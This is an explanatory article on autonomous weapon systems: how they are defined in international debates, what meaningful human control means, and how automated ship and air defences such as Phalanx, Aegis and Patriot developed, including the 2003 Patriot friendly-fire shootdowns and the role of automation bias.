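# The spread of autonomy in weapons and the erosion of human control

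## What makes a weapon autonomous, and what counts as human control?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, says in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that they typically attack missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and that an operator almost always watches and can step in. Landmines also fit this definition, but armies have used them with far less restraint. The ICRC also sees the limits on other autonomous weapons loosening, as armies extend autonomy to more kinds of target and to weapons meant for attack.

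Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. Much of that discussion has been about wording, specifically which weapons are "autonomous" and what "human control" over them requires.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

Calling a whole machine "autonomous" is misleading. A cruise missile can navigate autonomously for hundreds of kilometres, correcting its course against a stored map, and still strike only the building whose coordinates a planner entered. An anti-tank mine cannot move and may contain no computer, yet nobody chooses which vehicle sets it off. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American defence analysts, recommended in 2015 that people think about "autonomous functions" instead of calling entire vehicles or systems autonomous. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*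 (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) builds on this advice.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on two functions, selecting a target and attacking it, which specialists call the critical functions. The ICRC's definition includes mines, some loitering munitions (expendable flying weapons that can wait over an area and then dive onto a target), close-in weapon systems (the short-range, radar-directed guns and missile launchers that are a ship's last defence against missiles) and active protection systems (which shoot down rockets heading for a tank), though some of these count only in certain modes. Autonomous navigation is not enough to meet the definition, nor is "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined. Software that only helps people decide is also excluded.

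None of this requires artificial intelligence. An autonomous weapon needs a sensor and a target profile, which is the sensor pattern, such as a radar signal or the image of a truck, that triggers an attack. A mine's profile can be as simple as a weight, while a newer weapon may use a neural network trained on thousands of pictures of tanks. In both cases, people describe a kind of target in advance, and anything that matches the description sets off the weapon. The political theorist Heather Roff, whom Lundgren and Wood quote, distinguishes machine autonomy from moral autonomy. Roff considers a machine autonomous if it operates while nobody is "immediately directing" it, even if it has no will or judgement of its own.

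### One attack, step by step

Suppose a commander wants to destroy the radar that directs an enemy's air-defence missiles, and has a radar-seeking loitering munition, which is a small aircraft with a warhead and a receiver for radar signals in its nose. Military planners often split an attack into six phases (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). Five everyday verbs are enough to describe this attack: find, identify, decide, fire and abort.

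The munition can find the radar on its own by detecting the signals that a working radar transmits. Its software can also identify the type of air-defence radar by comparing the frequency and rhythm of the pulses with a stored library. This comparison does not show what is next to the radar.

Deciding is harder to hand over to a machine. A human officer would ask whether the object is a lawful target, whether the likely harm to nearby civilians is out of proportion to the military gain, and perhaps whether the target is worth a munition. The munition follows a rule to attack if the signal matches and its source lies inside the permitted area. Lundgren and Wood therefore hold that machines never make decisions in any morally or legally relevant sense and "only ever 'execute processes'". The ICRC reaches a similar position on legal grounds, holding that the human who launches the weapon has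 decided on the attack.

But that human made only a general decision, such as to strike "any radar of this type, in this valley, before six o'clock". The user does not choose, and probably will not know, which radar will trigger the strike, or precisely when and where. The ICRC concludes that, before activating the weapon, the commander has to judge the lawfulness of every strike it could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. That may be feasible for warships, which stay military objects while the weapon is in the air. It is much less feasible for the example in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying passengers, but looks the same throughout.

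For this munition, firing means diving, and onboard software can start and steer the dive. Designers can also program the munition to abort automatically in some cases, such as climbing away if the signal stops or destroying itself when its fuel runs low. But in this example, calling off the dive because an ambulance has pulled up requires a person who has a view of the scene, a working radio link and enough time left to use it.

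A machine can thus carry out some version of every step, and it matters a good deal which steps people keep. Lundgren and Wood are much less troubled by a system that autonomously tracks a target a person has identified than by one that finds the target itself and then hands the tracking to a person.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers use three labels for these arrangements. A person is in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they can stop an attack the machine has begun, and out of the loop if they can do neither.

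The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe how a weapon is being used at a given moment, though people often apply them to the equipment itself. In semi-automatic mode, a ship's close-in weapon system tracks an incoming missile and fires only if the operator approves, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, the same system fires unless the operator stops it, which puts the operator on the loop. The operator can also fall out of the loop without a change of mode, because there is too little time to intervene. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, and an operator who needs twelve seconds to notice a mistake, understand it and press the button cannot stop the gun in time. A broken radio link has the same effect for someone supervising a drone.

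Labels such as "in the loop" also do not show how much the person knew. An operator who approves each attack in three seconds, based on a coloured symbol on a screen, is fully in the loop but may know less about the target than an officer who studied a valley for a week and then released a munition that nobody could recall. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can make approval meaningless even when the operator has plenty of time.

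### Two definitions and one munition

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It is binding inside the department but is not a statute. Its 2023 text, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage [attack] targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons with a person "on the loop", meaning an operator who can override them. The core sentence of the ICRC's definition is almost identical to the quoted wording.

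The ICRC and the directive differ in what they add to that sentence. The ICRC explains that an autonomous weapon strikes when something in its surroundings matches a generalised profile, so the user cannot determine in advance what it will hit. The directive has a separate class for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This class includes homing missiles that lock on after launch, provided crews use them in a way that makes it likely the seeker will encounter only the chosen target.

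The classification of the radar-seeking munition can depend on how it is used, even though the hardware stays the same. If the commander sends it to circle over a valley and attack any matching radar that switches on, it is autonomous under both definitions. If scouts have already located one radar and the commander launches the munition against it, the attack is arguably semi-autonomous under the directive, since an operator selected the target and the seeker only carries out the strike. On the ICRC's reasoning, it depends on whether the munition would strike only that radar or the first matching transmitter it came across. If any match will do, a generalised profile still triggers the strike, and the weapon is still autonomous.

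Much then depends on whether "specific target group" means one battery or every radar in a division. According to Lundgren and Wood, the US definition of an autonomous weapon covers even anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, along with missile interceptors and landmines. They think the definition is a sound starting point but too broad for most practical purposes.

Stricter definitions can leave no weapons in the category. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Radar-seeking munitions can't do this, so they wouldn't count, and the ministry could state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition so that it could say this. The ministry has since softened the definition. Lundgren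 and Wood also object to a 2022 proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which requires an autonomous weapon to be an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. They argue that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to field it lawfully, so the definition would settle in advance whether autonomous weapons can be legal.

In Geneva, states agreed on a broad characterization of these weapons. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced the next day that 128 countries had agreed. The agreed wording, as quoted by Lundgren and Wood, covers systems that can identify, select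 and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by their operator.

Nearly every word of that wording had been disputed. In September 2025, critics of "lethal" argued that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported a concern that the verb "identify" could narrow the scope, because a weapon might now have to perform three tasks to qualify instead of two.

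Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December working draft, a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. For a radar-seeking munition, entering a radar type and a search area is not the same as selecting a target.

### Meaningful human control

Agreeing on which weapons are autonomous doesn't settle how much control a person must keep when using one. Article 36, a British NGO that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapons, and by 2014 it was a central theme of the CCW talks (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). Part of its appeal was tactical, and Roff has called it a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table.

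The framework of human control turned attention from machines to people. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, adopted this framework partly because rules about people's duties should outlast any particular technology. The study argues that autonomy never completely displaces humans from decisions, but puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between a human decision to use force and the consequences.

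Horowitz and Scharre proposed three conditions for meaningful control in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They should know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful. And the weapon should be soundly designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that their control is effective in practice. These conditions don't require a person to control the weapon at the moment of impact. Soldiers have long fired at things they could not see, and Horowitz and Scharre were wary of any standard so strict that hardly any weapon in history would have met it.

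The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, set out a more theoretical account of human control in 2018. Liu and Xu trace it to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", its outcomes must lead back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted moral responsibility for its effects.

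A landmine fails the tracking condition badly. The soldier who lays it has reasons to stop enemy troops and to spare children, but the fuse responds only to weight. The radar-seeking munition does better because it responds to an active hostile radar, which is the commander's reason to attack. It does not respond to reasons for holding back, such as a clinic next door. Tracing can fail even with a human in the loop, if the operator who approved the attack had no idea how the software selected the target. This account demands more than a rule that a person must approve each attack. It is also harder to apply, because the person to whom the attack is traced may be a programmer or a general who was far from it. Some writers go further and treat control as spread across the whole targeting process.

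Governments have not settled on any of these accounts. The United States has criticised the phrase "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. The GGE on LAWS draft omits the word "meaningful" and uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Campaigners have noticed the omission, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'" during the September 2026 session.

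The draft attaches practical measures to its phrase. It says users should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters by learning while in use, and either someone must be able to deactivate it in time or it must be able to disable itself. Boulanin and colleagues had already proposed similar measures, along with control over the weapon's surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out. But Türkiye said in the group's closing discussion, according to a UN transcript, that the final text's references to control do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

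People can disagree about all of this and still agree on what to find out about a given attack:

- Who chose the particular target, as opposed to a type of target?
- How much time and space lay between the last human decision and the strike?
- What did the person who made that decision know about the target, its surroundings and the weapon?
- Could anyone have stopped it?

For the munition over the valley, the answers might be that nobody chose the particular radar and that the last human decision came two hours earlier and thirty kilometres away. The commander might have known the type of radar and the map but not what had parked there since the launch, and without a radio link nobody could have called the weapon back. For a ship's gun in automatic mode, nobody chose the particular missile to shoot down either, but the captain may have switched the gun on only minutes before, with a clear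 view of an empty sea, and a sailor sat at the switch with a few seconds to use it. Both weapons are autonomous under the American and ICRC definitions.

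## Why did ships and air defences get weapons that fire by themselves?

Navies and armies let defensive weapons fire by themselves because attacks had become too fast, and sometimes too numerous, for people to approve each shot. The technology developed over about forty years, starting with torpedoes that could steer themselves.

The American Mk-24 torpedo, nicknamed "Fido", first saw combat in May 1943. Aircraft dropped it into the sea to hunt German submarines, and underwater microphones around its middle guided it towards a submarine's noise. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes Fido as the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions in the attack itself. Under today's US directive it would count as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the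 submarine and the torpedo only chased it.

CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, selected its own target. It was anchored in deep water, with a torpedo inside and a sonar pointing upwards. The software ignored surface ships and released the torpedo when the sonar detected a hostile submarine. Although nobody supervised the mine, CNAS rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low, because there are no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

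Computers made air defence automatic. During the Second World War, Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the Mark 56, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calls the first automatic air defence system. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), radars and fire control have improved a lot since then but work on the same principle. Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945, and then the threat of atomic bombers, pushed the United States to automate more. From the late 1950s, its SAGE computers directed the air defence of North America. They combined reports from many radars into aircraft tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each aircraft, and the operators gave the order to attack. In 1956 the Navy began work on a smaller version for fleets,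 the Naval Tactical Data System.

### How much time a crew has

In October 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made Styx missiles. According to a history of ship defence on the reference site NavWeaps, navies had until then prepared to fight piloted aircraft and had little to stop a small, fast missile flying just above the waves. Even a small country could now use such missiles.

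A low-flying missile is hard to stop because the Earth's curve hides it from the ship's radar until it is close. For an antenna at height *h*, the distance to the horizon is roughly √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the radius of the Earth. Air bends radio waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using a radius a third larger than the real one. With heights in metres and distances in kilometres, that gives 4.12√*h*. The missile is also above the water, so its own horizon distance has to be added:

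radar horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

For an antenna 15 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√15 + √5), or about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in 84 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second takes 28 seconds. A taller mast doesn't help much. Doubling the antenna's height to 30 metres moves the horizon out to about 32 kilometres, which adds 22 seconds of warning against the slower missile and 7 against the faster one.

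Suppose a radar operator needs ten seconds to notice a new track, check that it is real and report it, and the officer in charge needs another fifteen to decide what it is and order the crew to fire. Against the slower missile, the ship still has almost a minute left, so a person can approve the shot. Against the faster missile, only three seconds are left for the ship's own missile to launch and reach its target.

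Several missiles at once can use up even the slower missile's 84 seconds. If the officer needs fifteen seconds for each of four missiles, the last order comes 70 seconds after the first detection, when a missile flying at 300 metres per second is about four kilometres away. Paul Scharre wrote in *Appropriate autonomy* (Armed Forces Journal, 2010) that American air defences have fully autonomous modes because a salvo of missiles can exceed people's capacity to respond.

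These calculations assume the ship relies on its own radar. A radar aircraft at 8,000 metres has a horizon of over 370 kilometres for the same missile, so in principle it could give the ship seven minutes' warning of even the faster one. Ships could therefore gain time without automation, but many sail without an aircraft overhead, and a radar can miss a small missile among the waves until it is well inside the horizon.

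### Phalanx, step by step

Phalanx is the close-in weapon system that the US Navy bought after the *Eilat*. It has a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with two radars in a white dome above it. The Navy put a prototype on a ship in 1973 and installed the first production gun on the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* in 1980. By February 2007 the manufacturers had built about 900 for 22 navies, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the Navy, that such weapons are meant to provide "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

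The crew does its part beforehand. It loads the magazine, switches the gun to automatic and, if necessary, adjusts the range of speeds at which the software will treat an object as a threat. Built-in stops prevent the gun from firing into its own ship. An attack then goes through these steps, for which NavWeaps gives approximate distances:

1. The search radar, which turns 90 times a minute, detects an object about 18 kilometres away and the software starts a track.
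2. The software tests the track. The object must be coming closer, its course and speed must allow it to hit the ship, and its speed must lie between the set limits.
3. If the object passes, the second radar locks onto it at eight or nine kilometres and follows it more precisely.
4. The gun opens fire at between three and four kilometres.
5. The second radar also follows the stream of bullets. The computer measures how far they are passing from the target and moves the gun until the gap closes.
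6. When the target disappears from the radar, or changes speed and course abruptly because it is breaking up, the gun stops or turns to the next threat.

The gun's target profile consists of tests of direction, course and speed, which do not identify the object. Phalanx also does not check for the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. A friendly jet flying fast towards the ship could therefore match the profile, and the crew is responsible for stopping the gun from firing at it.

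The naval history blog Naval Gazing gives much shorter distances than NavWeaps, with detection at about 5.5 kilometres and firing at 1.8. Distances vary with the version of the gun and the target. On Naval Gazing's figures, 12 seconds pass between detection and the first shot at a missile travelling at 300 metres per second, and 4 seconds for one travelling at 900. The gun takes about 3 seconds to react to a new target, which leaves a person about 9 seconds with the slower missile and 1 second with the faster one.

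Phalanx is effective to about 1.5 kilometres. The slower missile crosses that distance in 5 seconds, and the faster one in 1.7. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, so in that time it can fire about 375 rounds at the slower missile and 125 at the faster one. A sailor who is already watching might manage to stop the gun within five seconds, but wouldn't have time to find out what it is shooting at.

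Yet Phalanx has rarely had to defend a ship in battle. Naval Gazing reports that it first shot down a hostile missile in February 2024, 44 years after the first installation. The destroyer *Gravely* used it in the Red Sea to stop a cruise missile less than a mile away.

### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Phalanx defends one ship in the last seconds before an incoming missile would hit. Aegis works at much longer range and connects a warship's main radar, computers and missiles. The US Navy designed it from the late 1960s and introduced it in the 1980s. Its radar can follow more than 100 targets at once. A crew could not keep assessing that many by hand, so the Navy let crews write rules for the computer in advance.

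The US Navy calls these rules doctrine statements. Each is an if-then statement about a radar track, according to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander. The "if" part can use the track's position, course, speed and altitude, whether it is in the air or on the surface, its identity, and its reply to an identification signal. An invented example is "If an object is in the air, is approaching faster than 250 metres per second below 100 metres, and gives no friendly reply, engage it." Before a deployment, the crew studies the weapons it may face and writes statements to suit. It is supposed to update them when the ship moves to a new region, since a rule that suits one region may be dangerous in another.

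If its doctrine statements allow it, Aegis can detect a target and launch a missile without human input, while the crew watches and can intervene. SIPRI reports that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Montgomery says that in ordinary use, the Navy writes a requirement for human approval into the doctrine statements. There is also a switch with a physical key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, which disables the missile launchers.

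In interviews, former Aegis operators gave Montgomery two reasons for this. They thought the decision to kill belonged to the ship's commanding officer, and they didn't trust Aegis enough. They distrusted it partly because crews did not fully understand how the doctrine statements worked in combination, and partly because rough air and nearby coastlines can make a radar show false objects or miss real ones.

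Montgomery thinks this caution is becoming dangerous. Her paper opens with an invented scene in the South China Sea, in which missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit a destroyer before anyone has authorised its Aegis system to fire. The arithmetic behind the scene is sound, although the scene itself is not evidence. At that speed, a missile reaches the ship about 25 seconds after crossing the radar horizon, and the operator and officer in the earlier example needed that long. Against slower missiles, which have been far more common, waiting for permission is much less dangerous.

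### Patriot's second mode

The US Army's Patriot, a truck-mounted missile system that defends an area on land, can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode, like a ship's close-in gun. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes where the automatic mode came from. He found that Patriot in semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system before it. The automatic mode was so different that he asked an engineer at the main contractor about it. The engineer replied that they had adapted the mode's rules from Safeguard.

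Safeguard, which the US Army deployed briefly in the 1970s, was a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Once someone had given permission to start, the computer controlled the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and missing a warhead would have been disastrous. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly aircraft, where targets are much easier to misidentify.

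Early studies, in which Hawley took part, supported the view that Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. Its rules were too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably, and operators had few chances to influence an attack once it had begun. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use the automatic mode. The designers had included the mode because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

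From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, and in 1991 it used the system against Iraqi Scuds. Intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to direct step by step, so crews switched to automatic, which ended the operating rule from 1984. Unlike Phalanx, Patriot had an automatic mode before the Army had a clear use for it.

### Defences for bases and tanks

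To protect its bases in Iraq, the US Army put Phalanx on a trailer and called it C-RAM, for Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar. The first two systems arrived in May 2005. Because stray rounds can fall on people on land, C-RAM fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air if they miss, instead of the Navy's solid metal darts. SIPRI notes that C-RAM can also only attack incoming projectiles, while the ship's version can shoot at boats too. SIPRI attributes this restriction to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

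Israel's Iron Dome fires missiles at rockets. Its software calculates where each rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting. A crew can run it with or without approval for each launch, depending on the threat.

Active protection systems leave people the least time to react, because they fire at a rocket or missile only just before it hits the vehicle. According to a report that SIPRI cites, a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. The oldest of the 17 models SIPRI examined dates from 1978. The first to enter service, the Soviet Drozd, covered only the 60 degrees in front of a tank's turret. Israel used a later system, Trophy, in Gaza in 2014 and reported far fewer vehicle losses than in Lebanon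 in 2006.

No person can approve or veto a shot in half a millisecond. SIPRI found that all 17 models carry out the whole sequence by themselves once a crew has switched them on. The crew can turn the system off for the next few minutes or hours, but this doesn't stop a shot already under way.

### Why so few people objected

SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems as of November 2017, 63 of which had more than one type. Its map of these countries also covers "semi-automatic" systems, and the oldest model still in use was the Soviet S-75 from 1957, so the count doesn't establish that 89 governments allow a machine to fire unless someone stops it. CNAS (2015) counted only defences with human-supervised autonomous modes that protect bases and vehicles against attacks too quick for a person to answer, and found them in at least 30 countries. No newer worldwide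 count seems to have replaced SIPRI's, which researchers were still using in 2021.

These weapons spread with little public debate. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns on autonomous weapons, says that Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper have raised comparatively few legal and ethical concerns. One reason is that the case for them is strong. A ship that waits too long to fire gets hit, and nobody dies if the gun destroys a harmless drone or a decoy. CNAS adds that operators can quickly return Aegis and Patriot to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

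*Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, describes the older weapons as mostly defensive, often fixed in one place next to their operators, and limited to set target profiles. People usually defend these weapons on similar grounds, saying that they protect a fixed point, hit objects rather than people, and work in a small space that someone is watching. These arguments all hold when Phalanx shoots at a missile, but they are much weaker for systems that also attack aircraft with people on board.

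Weapons that defend a fixed point can cover areas of very different sizes. Phalanx has an effective range of 1.5 kilometres, so it covers about seven square kilometres, usually of empty sea. Russia's S-400 can reportedly hit targets 250 kilometres away, so it covers almost 200,000 square kilometres. It may be defending only a single city, but airliners cross an area that large all day. Crews of such systems usually have to enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft so that the computer can calculate where it is safe to fire.

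These weapons can also hit targets with people in them. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), its official fact sheet on Phalanx, lists high-speed aircraft among the targets that the gun engages automatically, and the newest version can also attack helicopters and small boats. That version has a camera that lets operators identify a target by sight before firing, according to *Last line of defense* by RTX, the manufacturer, but the camera only protects people if operators have time to use it. Patriot and Aegis were built to fight aircraft from the start, and both have been involved in shooting down aircraft by mistake.

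CAPTOR had no one watching it, but it was probably safer than Patriot, which had a trained crew, because there were hardly any people where CAPTOR worked. Active protection systems can endanger people even though a tank crew sits right beside the weapon, because the crew can't check a shot and infantry or civilians may be standing nearby. In 2017 SIPRI reported that the United States had never formally fielded such a system, partly out of concern for people nearby.

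The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, also protects a fixed place under human watch, but it aims at people. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, finished it in 2010 and originally designed it to detect, warn and shoot intruders by itself. Possible buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password and fire by hand, and told a reporter that every customer used it that way. The buyers' request suggests that a fixed and guarded position was not enough to make an automatic weapon acceptable, and that it mattered a great deal that Phalanx's usual target had no one inside.

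The lack of protest may have done harm. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who studied 28 air defence systems for Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control*, argue that operators have gradually turned from active controllers into passive supervisors, and that states, by using these systems routinely, have made a smaller human role seem normal without ever debating it. That is hard to dispute for incoming missiles, but it is less clear that acceptance carries over to other targets. For decades the US Navy required a key for Aegis to launch its missiles, and the buyers of the Korean gun insisted that a human pull the trigger.

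## What happened when people had to supervise automatic air defences?

The 1991 Gulf War ended the US Army's rule against using Patriot's automatic mode. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic mode the default, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper for a think tank at Georgetown University. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war, but Hawley, the Army psychologist, was less so, partly because of reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper on what goes wrong when people supervise automated air defences, but he could not persuade the developers of the system and its training to be more cautious. The Army later cut operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

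During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second aircraft of a pair, according to the official summary quoted in The Register (2004). A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew's equipment sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) radio query and got no reply. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the crew fired. Both men in the Tornado died before either had begun to eject. The ministry found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules for self-defence.

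Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and the missing IFF reply. According to the ministry's summary, the criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent to the base. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have. In a written statement to Parliament, the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) also blamed the rules of engagement, which he said were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

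The Tornado's crew probably didn't know that anything was wrong. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the IFF equipment had apparently lost power while seeming to work normally. The Patriot crew was newly trained, and vital parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, according to a separate FlightGlobal report. The battery was therefore operating in what the reports call "autonomous mode", which here means that it was cut off from the wider network, not that the missiles fired by themselves.

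It is uncertain whether the battery was in automatic mode. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a misidentified track. But Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's decision to switch to automatic mode and assume that nothing else had to change. If someone did approve the shot at the Tornado, that person was in the loop but had only a wrong symbol and a missing reply as evidence.

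### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before the system fired again. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could still classify a track as a missile and select it for attack, but it could not fire until someone returned the launchers to ready status.

In early April, radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, at the battalion command post that oversaw the batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes that the director only wanted the launchers prepared in case the battalion decided to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and only standby was keeping them from firing, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

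The interceptor was a PAC-3, a Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target and destroys the target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker instead found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The missile hit the jet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

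The standby procedure added a human step before each launch, which was supposed to give people more control. But it also meant that a "ready" order, normally a precaution, now released a missile. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the interceptor in flight, which Patriot allows. Hawley thought this unfair and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias.

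He gives no timings for either attack. Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence, described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

In a third incident, two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the fighter bombed a radar in response. Kahn and colleagues count this as a case of a pilot mistaking the battery for an enemy missile site, so the misidentification was mutual.

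After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews had to ask permission first, and a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction might have done. A similar restriction was still in force in 2017.

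### Two out of eleven

American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements of all kinds in the war, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Nine were successful attacks on ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, the Tornado and the F/A-18. Hawley's 2017 account is slightly inaccurate because it describes all eleven as ballistic-missile engagements.

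The figure is high in large part because there were so few real targets. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of major combat, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles, according to a Pentagon advisory panel whose findings SpaceNews reported. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for each hostile missile. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500, though the error rate for aircraft that Patriot actually tracked must have been higher, because many flights never came near a battery. With that many friendly flights and only nine missiles to shoot at, even a small error rate can make mistakes a large share of all attacks.

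A system that labels almost every friendly aircraft correctly can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it reports a missile, and those are the cases in which it fires. The Army had trained its crews to trust the system without question.

### Why the crews did not catch the mistakes

Hawley led a team at the Army Research Laboratory that spent much of 2004 reviewing documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train. The team identified two main causes. One was "undisciplined automation". Patriot's designers had automated every function they could and left the rest to the operators, who mostly had to watch the engagement and override the software if it was wrong. The other was "automation misuse", meaning that crews relied on the software without checking it. The team was careful not to blame the crews too much, because they had done what their training and commanders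 encouraged.

Hawley argues that supervising a machine is often harder than operating it. Operators struggle to stay alert for hours while nothing happens, and a long run of correct results makes checking seem unnecessary. Those who rarely control an engagement themselves also lose practice. As a result, they are slower to notice and understand unusual events. They therefore need a deeper understanding of the system than someone who runs it by hand, but the job gives them fewer chances to acquire it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that the official requirement for "positive human control" often meant just having "a warm body" at the controls.

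The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, came to a similar conclusion in 2005, finding that most of Patriot's operation was autonomous and that operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could have more say without slowing the decision much.

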